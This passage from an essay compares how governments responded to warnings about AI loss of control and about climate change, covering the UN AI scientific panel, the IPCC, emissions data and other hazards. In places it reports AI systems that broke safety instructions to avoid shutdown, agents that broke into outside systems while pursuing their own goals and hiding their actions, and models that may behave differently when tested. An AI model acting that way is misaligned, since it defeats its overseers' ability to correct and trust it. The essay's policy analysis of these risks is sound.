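The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. An advisory body set up by Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023 recommended it, and governments promised to create it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. After an open call, the secretary-general recommends a list of members for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

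The panel must publish one report a year reviewing existing research on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts" and may add shorter briefs. It may not prescribe policy or deal with military uses. The resolution does not mention loss of control, though the list of subjects for the annual meeting of governments includes human oversight of AI. Many states supported the panel for reasons other than the old warning. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, stressed fair access and help with building technical skills.

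The resolution passed without a vote. The United States did not ask for one, although at the same meeting it forced a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. Its position had hardened by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The American representative asked for a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee,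 whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

The members met online in March and in Madrid in April, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers far more than Turing or Wiener worried about, including jobs, schools, deepfakes and AI companions for lonely people. It also mentions an automatic translation from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, that turned smallpox into syphilis. The panel states plainly that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking", and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

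Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution limits each year's Dialogue to two days, and the Dialogue's two co-chairs write a summary, so no state has to agree to a text. This may change a little at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, because its co-chairs must consult governments and look for "common understandings" on priorities. The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform that meeting, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

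The panel focused fully on the old warning in September 2026, when it devoted its first brief to the attack on Hugging Face. It defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel's announcement of the brief, its co-chair, Bengio, said researchers had long expected trouble if three conditions occurred together: an AI system had a goal its developers had not intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it do so. He said all three had now occurred "in a real system, not a laboratory".

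The panel offered two explanations for the attack. The simpler was that the developer had neglected basic computer security. The more worrying was that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. The brief came out as an unedited advance version about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The panel can publish such briefs quickly, but they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as Tony Oweke points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

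A strict count of the delay could therefore end in 2026, 66 years after Wiener's article, when an international body first devoted a separate assessment to loss of control. Ending the count at the founding resolution instead gives nearly the same delay, 65 years.

### The UN panel beside its climate predecessors

The table compares the UN panel with the six-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases and its replacement, the IPCC. The last row uses the United States as the leading power because it was the largest contributor to the UN system in the 1980s and is home to most of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

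| | Advisory Group, 1986 | IPCC, 1988 | UN AI panel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Three sponsoring organisations, two members each | States are the members, and they nominate the scientists | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
| Who approves the text | The experts themselves | Governments, line by line for the summaries | The experts, by broad consensus |
| Pace | No fixed schedule | First report in 21 months; now six to seven years per cycle | First report in about four months, then one a year, with briefs in between |
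| Mandate | No agreed list of questions | Science, effects and possible responses | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
| Stance of the United States | Wanted governments to run the assessment | Proposed it | Let the resolution pass, then voted against the members |

The UN panel's experts write and approve their own text, as the Advisory Group's did. The report explicitly does not represent the views of the UN or any government. Unlike the Advisory Group, the panel has a General Assembly mandate, a regular date for its report and an annual audience of governments.

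The UN's AI panel is less secure than the IPCC in two ways. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during the session that begins in September 2027, after only one full annual report. The resolution also provides no new money for the panel. Instead, the Assembly asked UN offices to support it from existing resources and encouraged donors to help. The first donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation.

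The politics have also reversed since the 1980s, when American officials pressed for government control of the climate assessment. In the talks on the AI panel, developing countries wanted more government involvement, while rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for it. This account comes from Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He may be more sympathetic to that bloc's reasons, but the panel's design supports his account of who won.

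### Why governments acted when they did

The timing suggests that the release of ChatGPT prompted governments to create these panels. The Bletchley summit took place less than a year after OpenAI released it, and governments had shown little interest in artificial intelligence before then. Guterres recalled in the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* that when he mentioned artificial intelligence in his first opening address to the General Assembly in 2017, only two other world leaders used the term.

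ChatGPT alone does not explain why ministers discussed loss of control. Governments could have responded to a program that writes essays with committees only on cheating, jobs and false information. Somebody had to connect it with the possibility of people failing to control a much more capable machine, and a small research community had continued to make that argument. Bengio was a prominent link between the warnings and the institutions. He signed the 2023 letter in favor of a pause, then led the Safety Report and now co-chairs the UN panel. Bert Bolin played a similar role in climate, going from the Villach meetings to the chair of the IPCC. The older warnings about machines had not produced an institution by themselves, but they probably helped put loss of control on the ministers' agenda.

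Measured trends played a smaller part in the decisions. METR's task-horizon chart, for example, was published six months after governments promised to create the UN panel. The experts have since used such measurements to explain how fast AI is changing. The panel's July report cites research that found the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months.

The safety institutes and the UN panel already existed when several developers disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into outside systems, so those incidents cannot explain the panel's founding. But they gave the panel a real case to examine and made its subject more urgent.

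### Should AI have its own IPCC?

Some people wanted a panel more like the IPCC. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the Financial Times for an AI equivalent. The main argument for giving governments a larger role is that officials would learn the subject and find it hard to disown the findings, as with the IPCC. This could matter even more for AI than it did for climate, because most countries, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess the most capable models themselves. The UN panel also cites a count of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the main discussions of how to govern AI.

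Oweke says any such panel has to keep governments from interfering so much that nobody trusts the science, without shutting them out completely, because then they may ignore it.

The most obvious objection to copying the IPCC is that AI changes too fast for its process. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold during a six-year assessment, even at the slower rate, and between three and eight times in the year between the UN panel's reports. By the time governments had agreed on a text line by line, developers would have long since replaced the systems it described.

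This objection is weaker for questions whose answers change slowly. The number of tasks an AI model can do changes from month to month, but whether anyone can reliably control a system more capable than its makers may change more slowly. A panel that works slowly could ask conditional questions about AI, as Charney's group did about carbon dioxide, and leave the latest test scores to others.

Critics also argue that there is too little research to assess. By 1988 climate scientists had thirty years of carbon dioxide readings and several working models of the atmosphere. The workshop on risk modelling found that experts on AI risk still had no agreed way to calculate the danger in 2026. The UN panel lists many other gaps, including how much AI helps non-state groups with biological and chemical weapons and whether AI rules work in practice. It counted over 40 types of governance instrument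 and found that they rarely measure real-world effects.

An AI panel could still be useful despite the thin evidence. Charney's group had only five model predictions, though all five estimated the same quantity. AI researchers have published many more papers but have no comparable number for the chance of losing control of AI. A panel could tell governments where experts disagree and which experiments might settle the matter, but it could not give them a figure as solid as Charney's 3°C.

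The companies' control over evidence is harder to overcome. The UN panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. These companies largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share. Climate scientists did not depend on oil companies for evidence in this way. Under the resolution, the UN panel's task is to review existing research, so it cannot demand more evidence. Replacing its experts with government representatives would not help unless their governments also passed laws to open the companies' records.

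Even with full access, researchers could face a problem that climate scientists do not have with thermometers. Some models may recognise when people are testing them, and could then behave better than usual or hide what they can do.

The American vote is another reason to keep governments away from the text, because a panel of states working by consensus would give a veto to a government that thinks the UN should have no role in the field. Under the present rules, the United States can vote against the experts but cannot weaken what they write. This independence also has a drawback. The American government had some stake in the IPCC's results because it had helped create the IPCC and took part in its work. It has no such stake in the UN panel, although most of the companies the panel needs to understand are American.

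Four of the panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke, so independence from governments does not make the panel independent of industry. Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel also has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed. The founding resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and while they serve, but it does not bar anyone for having them. A complete ban would exclude many of the people who know the systems best, so the panel's credibility depends on how openly it handles these interests. In February, Britain asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports and settling differences. The resolution had left these rules vague because governments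 could not agree on them.

A different criticism is that no panel on this subject can be purely scientific. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that experts make a political choice when they decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk. He objects to a report that warns of power concentrating in a few companies while encouraging countries to adopt AI, often with those companies' help. The IPCC has faced similar choices, most clearly when its economists assigned different monetary values to lives in rich and poor countries. Governments could reject that calculation, whereas only other members can reject one made at the UN panel.

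### Evidence that arrives too late

The panel itself raised the most serious difficulty with all scientific assessments of AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but AI changes so fast that the evidence may come too late. Suomi gave a similar warning in the Charney report, where the delay came from the oceans. With AI, the delay comes from the research itself, because experts may take a year to study a system whose successor is already in use.

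The panel's caution makes this problem worse. Its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that it included only findings with broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That rule protects the panel from charges of alarmism, but it also delays any warning that only some experts accept. Ressa still said that after the July report the world could no longer claim it did not know. Her claim is fair about the lack of reliable control methods, but nobody yet knows how likely a catastrophe is, and governments that wait for agreement on that may act too late to prevent one.

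Some governments and companies have acted without waiting for an assessment, though mostly through non-binding agreements. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). That month, the United States and China also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, according to Axios. Both arrangements could reduce the danger, but neither provides for experts to judge how large it is.

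About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio, argued in October that voluntary commitments were not enough. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models with advanced hacking skills and to keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to keep such models off outside networks at first. Unlike the IPCC, their proposed body would mainly set rules. The European Union's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the EU's own AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

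On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked for an international framework with "credible, independent oversight mechanisms", in the words of WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), and called on states at the close to begin discussing it. President Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market.

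Guterres was trying to use his senior UN post to move governments from warnings to negotiations, as Mostafa Tolba had done for climate. But Tolba had the ozone treaty to build on and years left in office, whereas Guterres has no comparable treaty on AI and steps down at the end of December.

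## Whether the climate warnings were heeded

Governments heeded the climate warnings by founding institutions, but did far less to cut emissions. In 1992 they adopted the climate convention that Tolba had sought, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by about two-thirds.

### Heard by 1988

By the autumn of 1988, the warning had reached the top of government. In August, George H. W. Bush, running for president, promised to answer the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". In September, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told the Royal Society that humanity might have begun "a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". Revelle had used much the same words before Congress early in 1956, a year before his testimony about deserts.

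People who heard the climate warnings did not always act on them. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner writes that the movement spent years making better graphs and repeating that 97% of scientists agree, hoping that people who knew the facts would pressure their governments. Instead, the constant talk of doom produced a lot of denial and helplessness. This is one participant's impression and not a measurement, but President Trump, for example, has heard the warning and still called climate change a hoax.

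### Counting the delay

The length of the wait for an institution depends on who gave the first warning.

| Starting point | Institution | Delay | Was it a warning of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | IPCC, 1988 | 92 years | No, he welcomed warming |
| Callendar, 1938 | IPCC, 1988 | 50 years | No, he expected benefits |
| Revelle, 1957 | IPCC, 1988 | 31 years | Yes, in his testimony |
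| Turing, 1951 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | 72 years | Yes, but he asked for nothing |
| Wiener, 1960 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | 63 years | Yes |
| Good, 1965 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | 58 years | Only as a condition |

The fairest comparison is probably between Revelle's testimony of 1957 and Wiener's article of 1960, because both men named a harm and wanted somebody to do something about it. By that measure, governments took about twice as long to respond to the warning about machines. Counting from Arrhenius would remove the contrast, since that delay of 92 years is longer than any of the machine delays, but Arrhenius was not warning anybody. In a popular book of 1908 he hoped that carbon dioxide would bring "more equable and better climates", and Callendar thought it would hold off the return of "deadly glaciers". If people who merely described a mechanism count for climate, they should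 count for machines too. The English writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863, 160 years before Bletchley, that machines were evolving and would one day rule over people.

There is also a case for counting back from the first serious harm instead of forward from the warning, because an institution is most useful if it leaves time to act. For climate, the European heatwave of 2003, which killed tens of thousands of people, is a reasonable candidate for that harm. Peter Stott and two colleagues estimated the following year that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a summer. Governments had founded the IPCC 15 years before the heatwave. For machines that escape control, the best candidate so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, less than three years after the Bletchley summit.

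On this measure governments were early both times, though by much less with AI. The measure has its own weaknesses. Scientists could not have linked a particular heatwave to carbon dioxide much before 2004, so earlier harm may have gone uncounted. If the attack on Hugging Face was too minor to count, the first serious harm from AI has yet to happen. Officials in 1957 or 1960 also could not have known how long they had.

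### Emissions since the first warnings

Governments had at least 15 years' notice of serious harm from warming. The table shows how emissions and the carbon dioxide in the air changed. The earlier figures are rounded. The last column applies Myhre's formula, with 0.8°C of warming per watt, to the carbon dioxide in the air at the time.

| Year | Milestone | Fossil emissions, billion tonnes a year | Carbon dioxide in the air | Eventual warming at that level |
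|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Revelle's testimony | 8 | 315 ppm | 0.5°C |
| 1988 | IPCC founded | 22 | 351 ppm | 1.0°C |
| 1992 | Climate convention | 23 | 356 ppm | 1.0°C |
| 2026 | Latest projection | 38.2 | 428 ppm | 1.8°C |

The 2026 figures come from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the yearly tally by an international group of scientists. By 1990, when the IPCC first reported, people had released roughly 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by burning fossil fuel and making cement. They have released about 1,100 billion tonnes since, so more than half of the total dates from after governments had an official assessment of the problem.

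Emissions growth has slowed from more than 4% a year between 1957 and 1973 to about 1.7% a year from then until 1988, and about 1.5% a year since. Most of that slowdown came before the IPCC existed, when two oil crises made fuel expensive. The falls in emissions since 1988 also had little to do with warnings. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, links a fall of 3.3% to the break-up of the Soviet Union, one of 1.5% to the financial crisis and one of 5.7% to the Covid pandemic. Emissions rose again after each fall.

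The Global Carbon Project expects fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, though the change could be anything from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6% (Carbon Brief, *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026*, 2026). Oil accounts for most of the decline, because the conflict in Iran closed the strait of Hormuz, while emissions from coal rose slightly. Peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia more than offset this decline, so total emissions, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes, are expected to reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

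UNEP, the UN agency that Tolba once ran, publishes a yearly comparison of what governments promise with what their climate goals require. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces part of the latest summary. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. Governments promised in the 2015 Paris Agreement to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, but UNEP now considers exceeding that limit "imminent and unavoidable".

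The Earth has warmed by about 1.4°C, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). UNEP expects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and 2.1°C if they also meet their promises to reach net zero, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). To return to 1.5°C by the end of the century, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their pledges add up to 11 to 15%. They would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. All present removal methods other than planting trees together remove less in a year than burning fuel emits worldwide in half an hour.

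### What did change

Warming projections have fallen since governments signed the Paris Agreement. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn puts the expected warming at that time at around 4°C, while UNEP's own figure is 3 to 3.5°C. The 2.8°C now projected is lower than either, but part of the improvement comes from a change in UNEP's method. That change accounted for a third of the 0.3°C fall between 2024 and 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

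The best news is about clean energy. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, and since the Paris Agreement solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. The Global Carbon Project estimates that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, with half of that saving in China. Forty economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while still growing, compared with 22 in the decade before. But those forty produce only 26% of the world's fossil emissions.

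Laws and taxes also had some effect. UNEP examined more than 220 evaluations of climate policies and found that those aimed at electricity had cut that sector's emissions by 9% on average, according to EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026). The cut is relative to what emissions would have been without the policies, so a country's actual emissions may still have risen. Carbon taxes and emissions trading achieved cuts of 5 to 13%, according to El Balad's *خفض الانبعاثات بنسبة 45% بحلول 2035 ضروري للعودة إلى مسار 1.5 درجة* (2026). The economists Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser had earlier estimated that all national climate laws together prevented 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1999 and 2016, about as much as the world now emits from fossil fuels in a year.

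### Why an assessment body did not bring cuts

The IPCC could not order cuts, because its task is only to review research. The 1992 climate convention could have bound rich countries to definite limits, as most European governments wanted, but President George H. W. Bush refused. In 1988 he had promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Under the final text, rich countries only had to aim to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000. American carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 were about a sixth higher than in 1990.

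Cutting emissions faced two obstacles, cost and free riding. In 1988 nearly every economy ran on coal, oil and gas, and the alternatives were expensive. Free riding occurs when a country benefits from other countries' efforts without making its own. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, a net gain of $150. A country that suffers 2% of the damage would pay the full $50 to save itself $4, so it does better to wait for others to act. A scientific assessment can correct these figures and still leave the country with the same incentive to wait.

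Later treaties ran into the same difficulty. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for rich countries but none for China or India. Months before the final talks, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The United States never ratified the protocol. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement therefore let each country choose its own target and included no penalty for missing it. Nearly every state joined, but the agreement gives them little reason to do more than they had already planned.

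Organised opposition made all this harder, and it grew because the warnings had begun to lead to action. Before 1988 fuel companies had no treaty to fight. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on emissions and told the public that the science was doubtful. In 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in a draft for members that the basic science of greenhouse warming "cannot be denied". The coalition continued its campaign anyway, much as Exxon's executives contradicted their scientists. In 1998, after Kyoto, a group that met at the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to convince ordinary citizens that the science was uncertain.

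Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, holds rich nations' inaction and "deception and obstruction by fossil fuel interests" directly responsible for the world's position, according to Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report*. This is easy to believe of the United States, where carbon prices and other well-designed measures go unused because Congress won't adopt them, according to an article in Resources, an American magazine on environmental policy. Organised doubt is a weaker explanation for the world as a whole. China accounts for well over half of the growth in fossil emissions since 1990, and its government wanted cheap coal for its factories regardless of American lobbying. Most countries where few politicians disputed the science also moved slowly. Doubt probably did the most damage by keeping the United States, the largest historical emitter, out of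 Kyoto, which gave other countries an excuse to do less.

### The American withdrawals of 2026

The United States formally left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered his government to leave the 1992 convention, the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. The convention requires a year's notice, so the United States could not leave it before 2027.

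UNEP estimated in 2025 that the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and the policies that came with it would add about 0.1°C to global warming. The American government asked the agency to remove data about the United States from that year's report, which UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, called "obviously impossible", according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The State Department then announced that it "does not support this report", according to Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). Under President Biden, the country had pledged to cut its emissions 61% below their 2005 level by 2035, and it had cut them by 17% when Trump abandoned the target.

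In its 2026 report, UNEP found a smaller gap between what countries promise and what their policies will achieve, mainly because of the American withdrawal rather than progress. The American pledge no longer counted, so UNEP used the country's actual policies instead.

The United States proposed the IPCC but can now disown its conclusions, an outcome the panel was designed to prevent. American scientists can still contribute to research that the IPCC reviews, and other governments can still approve its summaries. According to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*, the date of the panel's next report is also uncertain, and it may come too late for the review of national efforts due in 2028.

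### Success or substitute?

One reading of this history is that the institutions succeeded, though their results came slowly. Nobody in 1988 could have replaced the world's power stations at a bearable price, but governments could agree on the facts, set up regular negotiations and pass the first laws. Some of those laws made clean energy cheap. The best example is Germany's, which from 2000 guaranteed a high price to anyone who fed solar electricity into the grid. Chinese manufacturers built factories to supply the demand. Without that market, solar power would probably have stayed expensive for longer, and fewer economies than today's 40 would be growing while cutting emissions.

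On the opposite reading, governments used the institutions as a substitute for action. Some American officials had supported the IPCC because it would delay decisions. The yearly conferences under the convention did not call on countries to move away from fossil fuels in general until 2023, 31 years after Rio. The official measure of failure has also become more forgiving. UNEP now compares pledges with a scenario that lets the temperature pass 1.5°C and come back down, which leaves a gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035, rather than 25 billion under the old scenario. UNEP states this openly, and its reason is sound, since the old path is no longer possible. In September the research group Climate Analytics similarly complained in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that another UNEP report, on what happens once warming passes the limit, hardly mentions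 a phase-out of fossil fuels.

The second reading is right about many officials' motives, but the institutions could have replaced action only if governments had been ready to act without them, and there is little sign that they were. When Tolba asked for a climate treaty in 1986, no group of governments was calling for limits on carbon dioxide. The first reading is also incomplete. German politicians also wanted to replace nuclear power and China wanted an export industry, so the fall in solar prices was not all due to the IPCC. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the institutions helped to lower expected warming from between 3 and 4°C to 2.8°C. That reduction matters a great deal to people on low-lying coasts, but it is far short of what governments promised in Paris.

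### What carries over to AI

*Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (Wiener and Rowell, 2025) draws lessons from climate policy for the most extreme dangers of AI. The campaigner who wrote about the climate movement's mistakes points out that Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not bring change in proportion to the problem, and expects the same of the attack on Hugging Face unless a broad public movement keeps up the pressure.

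The obstacles to action differ between the two risks. Far fewer parties would have to agree to hold back on AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, while billions of people burn fossil fuel. They could also act faster, since a company can postpone a training run in an afternoon, while replacing the world's energy supply takes decades. But restraint is harder to argue for with AI because of the benefits people expect from it. As the campaigner remarks, nobody ever claimed that coal would cure cancer. The incentive to free ride is at least as strong, since a company that slows down alone loses customers to a rival.

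The largest difference between climate and AI risks is timing. The Resources article points out that the worst climate risks lie decades or centuries ahead, while some experts expect catastrophic risks from AI within several years. The Paris Agreement came 27 years after the IPCC was founded. If those experts are right, an AI panel whose work took that long to reduce risk would be too late, however good its reports were.

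## The same explanations tried on four other risks

Two histories alone can't show which of their differences mattered, but other risks shared some of their features in different combinations. Four are especially useful comparisons: ozone loss, the splicing of genes from different species, asteroid impacts, and tiny machines that copy themselves.

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), a collection for the European Environment Agency, made a similar comparison. For each of 14 hazards, including asbestos and radiation, experts described when the early warnings came and what people did about them. All 14 hazards came from things already in use, so the collection can't show what happens to warnings about things nobody has built.

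### Ozone

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause cancer. Most gases break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere. CFCs survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine then reacts in two steps:

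Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. It can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Governments agreed on a framework, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, and on limits to CFCs, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that no one could prove much at the time. Thirty years of measurements had found no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the mid-latitudes, where most people live, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions.

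British scientists reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. The Vienna Convention came two months before the discovery of this "ozone hole" appeared in print, although EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* describes world leaders springing into action after the discovery. Benedick recalls that during the later talks on the Montreal Protocol, most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly because it didn't fit their models. He helped negotiate the protocol, so he has some reason to make it look far-sighted, and the hole may have worried the public more than the delegates. Still, scientists did not prove that CFCs were responsible until March 1988, six months after the protocol was signed.

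### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning experiments with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One step would have put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed that step.

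*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the worry spread in 1973, when researchers learned that a new enzyme made such splicing easy. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment.

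In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume the work under safeguards. Only four or five voted against the final statement. The next day, a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules. NIH issued full federal guidelines in June 1976 under its director, Fredrickson.

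The feared organisms never appeared. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone seems to have obeyed the moratorium and that scientists now widely agree the research was fairly safe. The NIH did not relax the rules much until the end of 1978.

### Asteroid impacts

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported that a thin layer of clay laid down when the dinosaurs died out contained far more iridium than the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. From the amount in the clay, they calculated that an asteroid about 10 km across had struck the Earth.

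Scientists can use school physics to estimate the energy of such an impact, which is half the asteroid's mass times the square of its speed. A rocky asteroid 1 km across weighs roughly 1.6 billion tonnes. At 20 km per second, it carries as much energy as 75 billion tonnes of TNT, about 1,500 times as much as the largest bomb ever tested.

NASA held a workshop on the danger of asteroid impacts in 1981, but little came of it. In 1990 Congress asked the agency for a study, and two years later a panel proposed six telescopes and a 25-year search. NASA did not adopt that plan. In July 1994, astronomers watched pieces of a comet crash into Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. In 1998, NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km within ten years and opened an office to coordinate the search.

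### Self-replicating nanotechnology

The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people would one day build "assemblers", machines small enough to put objects together atom by atom. Some could also copy themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, the number would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one machine into about 69 billion. Drexler pointed out that the raw materials would run out long before the machines outweighed the Earth, but he warned that tough replicators loose in the wild might consume living things faster than anything could stop them. He called this the "gray goo problem".

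The warning became famous in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy repeated it in Wired magazine. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, replied that the assemblers were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review nanotechnology in general. In their 2004 report, the two academies found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future and advised regulators to concentrate on the tiny particles that manufacturers were already making.

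By then Drexler himself had become less worried about accidents. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories would not need machines that could replicate on their own, so somebody would have to build a dangerous one deliberately. Governments have since written rules for nanoparticles, but 40 years after Drexler's book no official body has the job of watching for self-replicating machines.

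### The six risks together

The table compares all six risks on the same questions. "Experts' own product" means whether the specialists an official would naturally consult were making the thing the warning was about. The entries cover the years from the warning to the creation of the institution, or to the present for nanotechnology.

| Risk and first warning | Calculable mechanism | Measured trend | Sponsoring discipline | Experts' own product | Official assessment | Already existed | Years to an institution |
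|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 1957 | Yes | Yes, in the cause | Yes | No | Accepted the danger | Yes | 31 |
| Ozone, 1974 | Yes | Yes, in the cause | Yes | No | Accepted the danger | Yes | 11 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Accepted the danger | The technique did | Under 1; full rules after 2 |
| Asteroids, 1980 | Yes | No | Yes, but small | No | Accepted the danger | Yes | 18 |
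| Nanotechnology, 1986 | In part | No | No | Yes | Set it aside | No | None after 40 |
| Machine intelligence, 1960 | No | Only late | Only late | Yes | Set it aside | No | 63 |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. Ozone has a "yes" for its trend because CFCs were measurably increasing, even though nobody had measured an ozone loss over populated regions. The Keeling curve also records a cause, carbon dioxide, and not a harm. James Lovelock had found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, and other scientists then tracked their increase. But a rising cause may not show when the harm will begin. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica rose from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to more than 2 before it visibly affected the ozone, which then collapsed.

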